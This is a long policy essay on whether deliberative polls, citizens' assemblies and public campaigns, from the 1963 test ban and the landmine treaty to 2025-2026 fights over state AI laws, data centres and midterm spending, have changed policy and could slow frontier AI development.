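In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a deliberative poll on AI chatbots that Meta paid for and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed. After the discussions, participants in all four countries thought somewhat better of AI's effects. They were also willing to let chatbots behave like humans, as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Meta said it would take the results into account, but outsiders cannot easily trace any product decision to them.

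Anthropic's experiment that year gave the public a more direct role. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles it uses to train its models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into principles, about half of which overlapped in content with Anthropic's existing ones. The public's principles put more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

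Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, a small change that required little sacrifice from the company.

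The participants in Anthropic's experiment didn't talk to each other or hear from experts, so it was closer to an elaborate poll than to a citizens' assembly. Nobody measured whether they changed their minds. In all four cases the organisers asked how AI should behave or how society should use it, not whether companies should slow down. We therefore don't know whether the majorities who favour slower development would still favour it after a weekend of arguments about China, lost medical advances and the difficulty of verification.

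### Why the Irish assemblies mattered

Ireland has the best-known examples of deliberation leading to a change in the law. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair, recommended legalising same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a judge then spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Of the members who voted, 64 percent favoured allowing abortion whatever the reason. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

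The assembly seems to have influenced politicians more than voters. In an exit poll by the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they had not changed their minds on abortion in the previous five years. Many politicians had avoided the subject because they feared the reaction. The assembly showed them that ordinary people who had studied the issue would support a more liberal law than politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then endorsed most of the assembly's proposals.

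The Irish assemblies had two advantages that an assembly on AI would lack. Parliament had set them up, and the government had promised to respond. The Irish constitution can also be changed only by referendum, so a referendum was the obvious next step. The United States has no national referendums, so if an assembly recommended slowing down, Congress would have to pass a law and the government would then have to negotiate with China.

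Even in Ireland, governments did not act on many of the recommendations of citizens' assemblies, and voters rejected some that reached them. In March 2024, voters turned down two constitutional amendments on family and care by large margins. The amendments followed an assembly on gender equality, but the government had changed the wording on care. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he then rejected some, and parliament weakened others.

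### Expertise, cost and the choice of question

Members of the Irish assembly weren't doctors or lawyers, but they could question both and then decide a matter of values. Critics often object that ordinary people know too little about AI to make policy for it, but how much risk to accept for faster medical progress is also partly a matter of values. AI experts do disagree about the facts, including whether a loss of control is likely, so whoever picks the speakers can influence the result much more than on a subject where the facts are settled. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting opposing camps choose their own witnesses and check each other's briefing papers.

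The cost of a citizens' assembly is a weaker objection for a government than for a charity. France's climate convention cost more than €5 million, far more than a poll but a tiny fraction of what AI companies are spending on chips. Selection is a more serious problem, because people who give up several weekends are probably more interested in public affairs than those who decline. Recruiters can also break the rules. In 2018, the Irish assembly had to remove seven members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of at random.

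The sponsor's power to set the question is the hardest problem to fix. Meta learned what people wanted from chatbots without asking whether it should build more powerful ones. A campaign group could ask an assembly how to stop superintelligence without letting it consider whether to stop it. Ireland's Constitutional Convention partly addressed this problem. Parliament gave it eight topics, but it could add others, and it chose two more after holding public meetings around the country.

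## What have public campaigns over dangerous technologies achieved?

Governments can ignore polls and citizens' assemblies, so people who want to restrict a technology also march, lobby, boycott products and support candidates. It is hard to show that this pressure changes policy, because protests and policy changes can have the same cause. After a nuclear accident, for example, fear may lead people to protest and ministers to tighten the rules, even if the ministers ignore the protests. People also remember successful campaigns better than the many that won nothing, which makes pressure look more effective than it is.

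### What rain can show about protest

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, found a way around the problem of shared causes. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009. Rallies draw more people in dry weather. Once researchers account for how often it rains in a place in April, rain on a particular day is a matter of chance, unrelated to local politics. The researchers could therefore compare rainy counties with similar dry ones almost as if they had assigned small and large rallies at random.

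In the 2010 House elections, Republicans received more votes in counties where it had not rained on the day of the protests. The extra votes equalled about 1 percent of a county's population. In a county of 100,000 people, a dry day meant roughly 80 more protesters and, a year and a half later, 1,000 more Republican votes. That is about 12 votes per extra protester, with a margin of error from 4 to 21. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. Repeating the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 produced no effect as large.

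The figure of 12 votes is correct only if rain affected the vote solely by keeping people at home. Rain may also have spoiled the speeches or reduced publicity. Local newspapers ran 20 to 25 percent fewer articles about the movement where it rained. In that case, some of the extra votes came from better speeches or more publicity, and not from higher attendance. The difference of 1,000 votes between dry and rainy counties doesn't depend on this condition.

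Madestam and colleagues found that the rallies' effect on how members of Congress voted did not fade. If politicians had only learned from the rallies that many voters were angry, the effect should have faded as other evidence of voters' views came in. Counties that stayed dry on the day of the first rallies had about twice the attendance at the following year's rallies, and about 13 percent more local organisers in 2010, than counties where it rained. The first rallies seem to have built local groups that went on persuading their neighbours.

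The study measures the local effect of a bigger rally, so it misses any national effect of the Tea Party. The movement also had a party ready to take its votes. A movement to slow AI would find it harder to turn protest into votes while neither party has adopted its cause.

### Why 3.5 percent is not a target

The Tea Party rallies drew at most 0.3 percent of Americans. Many activists aim much higher because of the "3.5 percent rule", the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's observation that no government had survived a campaign whose largest event drew at least 3.5 percent of the population. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

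Commons Library explains that the rule comes from data on campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence. Huge crowds can bring down a ruler partly because soldiers and officials change sides. A government that faces demands to regulate AI can stay in office whether it agrees or refuses, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold. It might give way to far fewer people if they can swing an election, or hold out against far more if it thinks a rival country would benefit from the regulation. Twelve million American protesters would also put little pressure on the Chinese government.

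The 3.5% rule isn't reliable even for revolutions. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, notes that an uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, and that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Large crowds usually reflect much wider support, and a movement that drew the crowd without building that support could not expect the same result.

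### Does policy follow opinion?

Campaigners often try to win over the public first, hoping that politicians will follow. The best-known evidence against this strategy is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared polls on 1,779 proposed American policies with what the government did over the next four years. They found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups.

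Several political scientists have challenged this result. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that middle-income and affluent people agreed on almost 90 percent of the policies. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53 percent of the time. Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method would underestimate any influence the average citizen had, though Gilens and Page have disputed the simulations.

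The newest reply, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026), concerns Gilens's earlier finding that the government ignored the poor on policies where rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns divides these policies into those the rich liked more and those the poor liked more. Within each set, a policy was more likely to pass if more poor people supported it. But the policies the rich liked more passed more often overall, and by definition the poor were less keen on them. Combining the two sets therefore hides most of the relationship between poor people's support and a policy's chances of passing, an example of Simpson's paradox.

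Enns shows that different income groups hold such similar views that we can't tell from the data which group the government follows, so the data don't prove that politicians listen to the poor. The "affluent" in these data would have had a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in California could earn. When Enns treats the public as a single group, its views predict policy about as well as the positions of business groups do. Public opinion therefore probably matters, but so does organised opposition from companies.

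Gilens and Page found that even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. A campaign that needs a new law or treaty therefore has a harder task than one that only has to block something.

### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

In the 1950s, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Women Strike for Peace demanded an end to testing. The historian Lawrence Wittner traces their influence in History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. In 1956, President Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban, citing public fear of radiation. He endorsed a ban the next year, but on conditions the Soviet Union was certain to refuse, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. When the Soviet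 Union stopped testing in 1958, Eisenhower agreed to a moratorium.

Protesters had more direct access to President Kennedy. SANE's co-chair, Norman Cousins, carried messages between him and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and helped write the June 1963 speech that announced talks on a test ban treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling the main credit for moving the president towards the treaty. Wiesner was well placed to judge, but he had also wanted a test ban himself.

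The strongest rival explanation for the 1963 test ban is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which gave the talks new impetus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. Declassified documents at the National Security Archive show that American officials were also considering their allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that Kennedy himself had to win over a fearful public and a divided Senate. Protest probably explains why governments took up a test ban, but the missile crisis better explains why they agreed on one in 1963.

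Public pressure did not get the United States to hold back alone for long. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, Kennedy delayed American atmospheric tests for eight months and then went ahead. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) also lists domestic pressure to resume testing among the moratorium's problems, so voters were pushing in both directions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty met the objection about a foreign rival by binding the rival too. It still allowed underground tests, and Wittner writes in Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* that pressure to stop them declined once people no longer feared fallout.

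### The nuclear freeze

From the start, the American freeze movement of the early 1980s asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York, and that autumn voters in eight states approved freeze measures. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984, and both countries kept building nuclear weapons.

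Wittner nevertheless thinks the movement changed Reagan's approach. According to a Wilson Center summary of his argument, the movement forced the president to mount a major publicity effort against the freeze and made his advisers reconsider his pro-nuclear rhetoric. Reagan also opened talks on long-range weapons in the same month as the New York march.

But Reagan's first big arms agreement with the Soviet Union, on intermediate-range missiles, came only in 1987, well after the movement's peak. The obvious alternative explanation is Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons also helped, and his supporters credit his military build-up. The movement may well have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but it is a weaker explanation for the treaty.

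Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, 72 percent of Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger. The movement had persuaded the public to support mutual restraint, but because that support was conditional, Reagan could agree with the aim while rejecting the freeze.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

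European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops had the advantage of needing only to block approvals. In the late 1990s, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and some farmers' groups demanded that Europe keep GM crops out of its fields and shops. They pressured supermarkets as well as governments. By 1999, British chains were competing to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products. That June, ministers from five countries said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

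In 2006 the United States won a World Trade Organization case against the delays, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. The campaign was much less successful against imports, and European livestock eat large amounts of GM soya from the Americas.

In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro credit activists with seeing how vulnerable supermarkets were to public pressure. The main rival explanation for European opposition to GM food is mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that the disease had probably spread to people. The first large shipments of GM soya arrived that autumn, when many Europeans no longer trusted officials who told them a food was safe. European farmers and chemical companies also had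 less to gain from GM seeds than their American competitors did.

Biotechnology companies warned that Europe would fall behind the United States, and to some extent it did. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012. This is the clearest of the five cases in which public pressure overcame the argument about foreign rivals. But the risk to Europe was commercial rather than military, and it could still buy the products it declined to grow.

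Public pressure can stop a useful technology as well as a harmful one, so the success of the campaign against GM foods doesn't show that they were dangerous. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that approved GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

### The landmine treaty of 1997

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of civil organisations that began in 1992, wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, and in 1996 they agreed only on weak restrictions. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the convention. At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could outvote objectors, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

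Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the Mine Ban Treaty now binds 162 countries and that 94 have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Human Rights Watch has a stake in the campaign for the treaty, which it helped found, but the growth in membership and the destruction of stocks are real achievements. Mines and other explosives left over from war still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

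Historians generally credit the landmine campaign with making a complete ban a serious option and working closely with sympathetic governments. The best competing explanation for the treaty is that most signatories gave up little. The Cold War was over, few of them expected an invasion, and a 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross found that mines had limited military value. The United States, which relied on mines in its plans to defend South Korea, did not sign.

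Most members accepted the ban on anti-personnel mines even though Russia and China stayed out, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, citing the danger from Russia. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that these were the treaty's first withdrawals. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament said that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions", according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire 14.7 million mines. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia, but Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful.

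### Autonomous weapons

Since 2013, the coalition Stop Killer Robots has campaigned against weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. It wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). It has mainly sought these rules through the same consensus-based convention that failed to ban landmines.

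In November 2026, the convention's members agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

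The campaign deserves some credit for keeping the subject on the agenda, and government experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement before the November meeting. But the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross were also pressing for rules, so the campaign's contribution is hard to separate from theirs.

The consensus rule, which lets any single country block a treaty, is the simplest explanation for the lack of one. But supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did on landmines, so the rule doesn't fully explain it. A treaty made that way would probably not bind the countries most able to build autonomous weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop them. In both countries, public pressure has so far not overcome the fear of giving a military rival the advantage.

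### Conditions that recur

The campaigns differed in how visible the harm was, how much governments had to give up, and whether a limit was worth having if the main rival did not accept it.

| Campaign | Visible harm at the time | Cost to governments that agreed | Worth having without the main rival? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Radioactive fallout | Low, since underground tests continued | Not to either superpower for long | Partial ban |
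| Nuclear freeze | None yet, but widespread fear of war | High | No | No freeze |
| GM crops | None proven, but a recent food scandal | Some lost business | Yes | Very little cultivation |
| Landmines | Many deaths and amputations | Low for most, until Russia seemed a threat | Yes, for most | Ban without the great powers |
| Autonomous weapons | Limited so far | Possibly high | Not to the leading military powers | More talks |

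The three campaigns that won a substantial limit asked governments to give up fairly little, or settled for that. They could also either avoid a veto or benefit from one. Landmine campaigners left the forum where one state could block them, while a minority of European governments could hold up GM crops. Influential allies helped too, such as Cousins in the test ban talks and the Canadian government on landmines. A long pause in frontier AI would require governments to give up a lot, and many American politicians would reject one that did not bind China. In those respects, it is closer to the nuclear freeze than to the landmine treaty.

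Five cases are far too few to establish any of these conditions. Low cost usually accompanied visible harm, so we can't tell which mattered more, and different campaigns might suggest a different list. Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 suggests that low cost is not essential. Parliament banned the trade after a long public campaign, although opponents argued that France and other rivals would take it over. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain almost 2 percent of its national income a year for six decades.

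## Has public pressure changed AI law or company conduct?

Most of the pressure to restrict AI dates from 2023 or later, so its campaigners have had much less time than those who opposed fallout or landmines. They already have some successes. American states have kept the power to regulate AI, some towns have turned away data centres, and companies have reversed a few decisions after employees or customers objected. The evidence that pressure caused a decision is strongest when the people who made it gave pressure as their reason, or when one of them changed sides during the dispute, and much weaker when the decision merely came after a protest.

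### The fight over state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the ban in Trump's tax and spending bill, then softened it so that states with AI rules would lose only certain federal funds. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the bill.

The vote tally makes the Senate look more united than it was. Brown and O'Brien reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025) that Senator Ted Cruz had negotiated a five-year version of the ban with a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which exempted some laws that protect children and musicians. Cruz thought it would have passed easily. Blackburn backed out the night before the vote and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted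 to remove the ban. Blackburn's change of mind is therefore more important to explain than the final tally.

State officials had lobbied hard against the ban. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the ban's opponents. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress, and Blackburn said the states had protected children and artists while Congress had failed to act. On the other side, Sam Altman had told Cruz he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. These accounts are good evidence that organised opposition changed the result, but weak evidence that fear of superhuman AI did.

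Supporters of federal pre-emption (overriding state laws) tried again that December to pass it in the annual defence bill, but failed even though Trump had endorsed the idea. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition that ranged from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. Trump then signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The next plan was to attach pre-emption to popular child-safety bills, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported. By late November 2026, none of these efforts had produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency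 Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress limited state authority less and placed more requirements on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the 2026 drafts together until Trahan began revising the last one.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the tax bill, 2025 | Power to regulate AI for ten years | Nothing |
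| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Power over how developers build models, for three years | Publish safety plans and pass an audit every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Power to add new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Publish plans, report incidents and accept outside review |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | The same, plus disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement |

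The June draft included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). After the December defeat, Transformer had predicted that the industry would have to offer more in the next round. The two defeats probably explain the concessions of June and July, but the midterm elections better explain the last step, Trahan's outline. She published it 16 days after Democrats won the House, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to it, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

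### What the states passed, and what they dropped

California's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

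A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a means of shutting models down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it, though some industry groups objected. The law took effect in January 2026, along with AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Polls had also shown support for SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it, so public support alone cannot explain why he signed SB 53. Wiener had removed most of what the companies disliked, and a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency.

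New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and with fines of up to $30 million. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes removed the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has since adopted its own frontier safety law, SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing Trahan's office, that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced all three states' frontier laws with federal rules.

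Industry opposition does not always stop state AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, even though a trade group had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But in May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one that mostly requires companies to give people notice.

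The White House stopped a bill in Utah more directly. In February 2026 it wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. This is one of the clearest links between pressure and a decision in the state fights, and the pressure came from the president's staff. In June, the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. He plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

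### The money in the midterms

Two networks of political committees tried to make AI policy matter in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants a single, light set of federal rules. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First's non-profit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave one Public First committee a total of more than $2 million. The contest was thus largely between two parts of the AI industry, which makes it a poor measure of public pressure.

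According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better. A committee that backed 40 candidates with a 95 percent chance of winning and eight with an even chance would win 42 races on average, even if its advertisements persuaded nobody.

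Leading the Future did badly where the outcome was in doubt. It and a closely linked committee spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout, lost after its Republican arm spent more than $500,000 on them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But the candidates' party explains these results better than their views on AI, since Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future's network in a close Florida race, won, while several Republicans backed by Public First lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

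Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe how Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used anger about data centres to unseat Republicans. They quote a Republican lobbyist as saying that the message of beating China "did not resonate at all". But candidates who never mentioned AI also won, so a fair test of whether the issue helped would compare these Democrats with others in similar seats who ran on something else.

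The committees' advertisements mostly avoided AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised a Democrat for standing up to drug companies and another that repeated Trump's praise for a Republican. Such advertisements can help a candidate win, but the victory is not evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

### What happened to Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress on AI safety. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and groups that favour regulation spent more than $19 million supporting him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35 percent.

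The industry's money may have made little difference. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and about $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. The prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent on the day before the vote. Some observers conclude that the attacks helped Bores by making him famous, but Lasher's chances also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, so both may have gained as other candidates faded.

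If the aim was to keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress, it failed, since Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores (Fortune, 2026). Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, also disappointed Leading the Future, which spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him before he came out in favour of state AI rules. Public First had advertised for him too, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), so it's hard to say whether either side's money influenced him.

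The fight over Bores had a clearer effect on the donors. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million after an outcry among OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, also said he would not donate again. The timing and size of the employees' reaction are fairly good evidence that pressure changed Brockman's decision, although he had already given $25 million that year.

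Both networks then spent much less on the general election. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* breaks down roughly $73 million in spending, of which about $58 million went to primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that The Intercept attributed the retreat to the public's dislike of data centres and AI. Leading the Future has another explanation, which would apply even if AI were popular. It says advertising works better in primaries, when voters don't know the candidates yet.

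### Towns against data centres

Local opposition to data centres has stopped more identifiable projects than any other kind of pressure. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, estimated that between May 2024 and March 2025 local opponents helped block projects worth $18 billion and delay others worth $46 billion. In the following three months, it counted $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects. These totals use the developers' announced values, and some projects might have failed anyway because of high costs or a lack of electricity.

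Individual cases provide better evidence. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, publicly citing residents' objections, and said it would look for another site nearby. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex land for a large project that would have used city water. The developer switched to a design that needed much less water and went ahead with its plans outside the city limits. The protests changed both projects, but neither company gave up on building.

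Blocking a data center site slows frontier AI only if the company can't get the same computing power elsewhere at about the same time. Companies can usually propose several sites for each one they need, and they can keep training models in existing buildings while a new one waits. If enough towns refuse, companies will probably pay more and wait longer for electricity, and some may build abroad. That might slow American developers as a group, which would narrow their lead over China unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

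Local campaigns avoid the collective action problem that makes restraint so hard for developers. A town that refuses a data centre gets nearly all the benefit of less noise, more water and lower electricity bills, and it loses little if the next town accepts. Residents therefore have a reason to act without waiting for other towns, which may be why opponents of development won nearly all the local ballots that November. But because another town can accept the project, a successful campaign often moves it instead of stopping it.

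The White House has responded to complaints about electricity bills. In March 2026, after pressure from the administration, AI companies pledged to build their own power plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The administration's plan to pre-empt state AI laws also left decisions about where to put data centres to local authorities. Public anger is the most plausible reason for both. But a company that generates its own electricity can build faster than one waiting for the grid, so the pledge could even speed up AI development.

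### What employees have won

The best-documented success by employees is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest explains the decision far better than any other event does. However, Palantir and other companies took over the work, which is consistent with the futility argument. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

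In May 2024, OpenAI's employees won a change to the company's exit terms after journalists revealed that departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI released former employees from those promises. The link between the pressure and OpenAI's response is strong, and OpenAI gave up little by agreeing to the change. The change also made later warnings easier, because people could leave and speak publicly without risking most of their savings.

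"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter on coordinating the speed of AI research, was an appeal by employees of AI companies for the government to act. Many of their bosses also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, so the letter was hardly pressure on them. The signatories also disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the coordination themselves before the government stepped in.

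The letter has had no clear effect on policy. Two months after it appeared, the White House Accord provided for audits but no means of slowing down, and Trump rejected calls for restraint. Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI in September, but they were considering official talks before the letter. The letter's main achievement may have been to show executives how many of their colleagues would support a slowdown, which could make it easier for a company to try one.

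Two researchers left Anthropic shortly before Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Jon Benton accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon then resigned, warning that developers were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, repeated Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Martin reports. Amodei's essay came out within days. The resignations may have influenced the essay's timing or urgency, but they don't explain Amodei's basic position, because he had signed the July letter before either man resigned.

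### Letters, protests and boycotts

The most famous public letter about AI, published in March 2023, called on every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer agreed to pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI that July. The letter received wide press coverage and may have increased lawmakers' interest in AI, but ChatGPT's sudden success had already drawn their attention. An October 2025 letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence attracted over 100,000 signatures but did not lead to a ban.

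Street protests have been small and have won little. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did. Trazzi ended his fast without getting that statement. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. That is close to what Trazzi had wanted, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted it, and the answer commits Hassabis to nothing in practice because nobody expects every company and country to join a pause.

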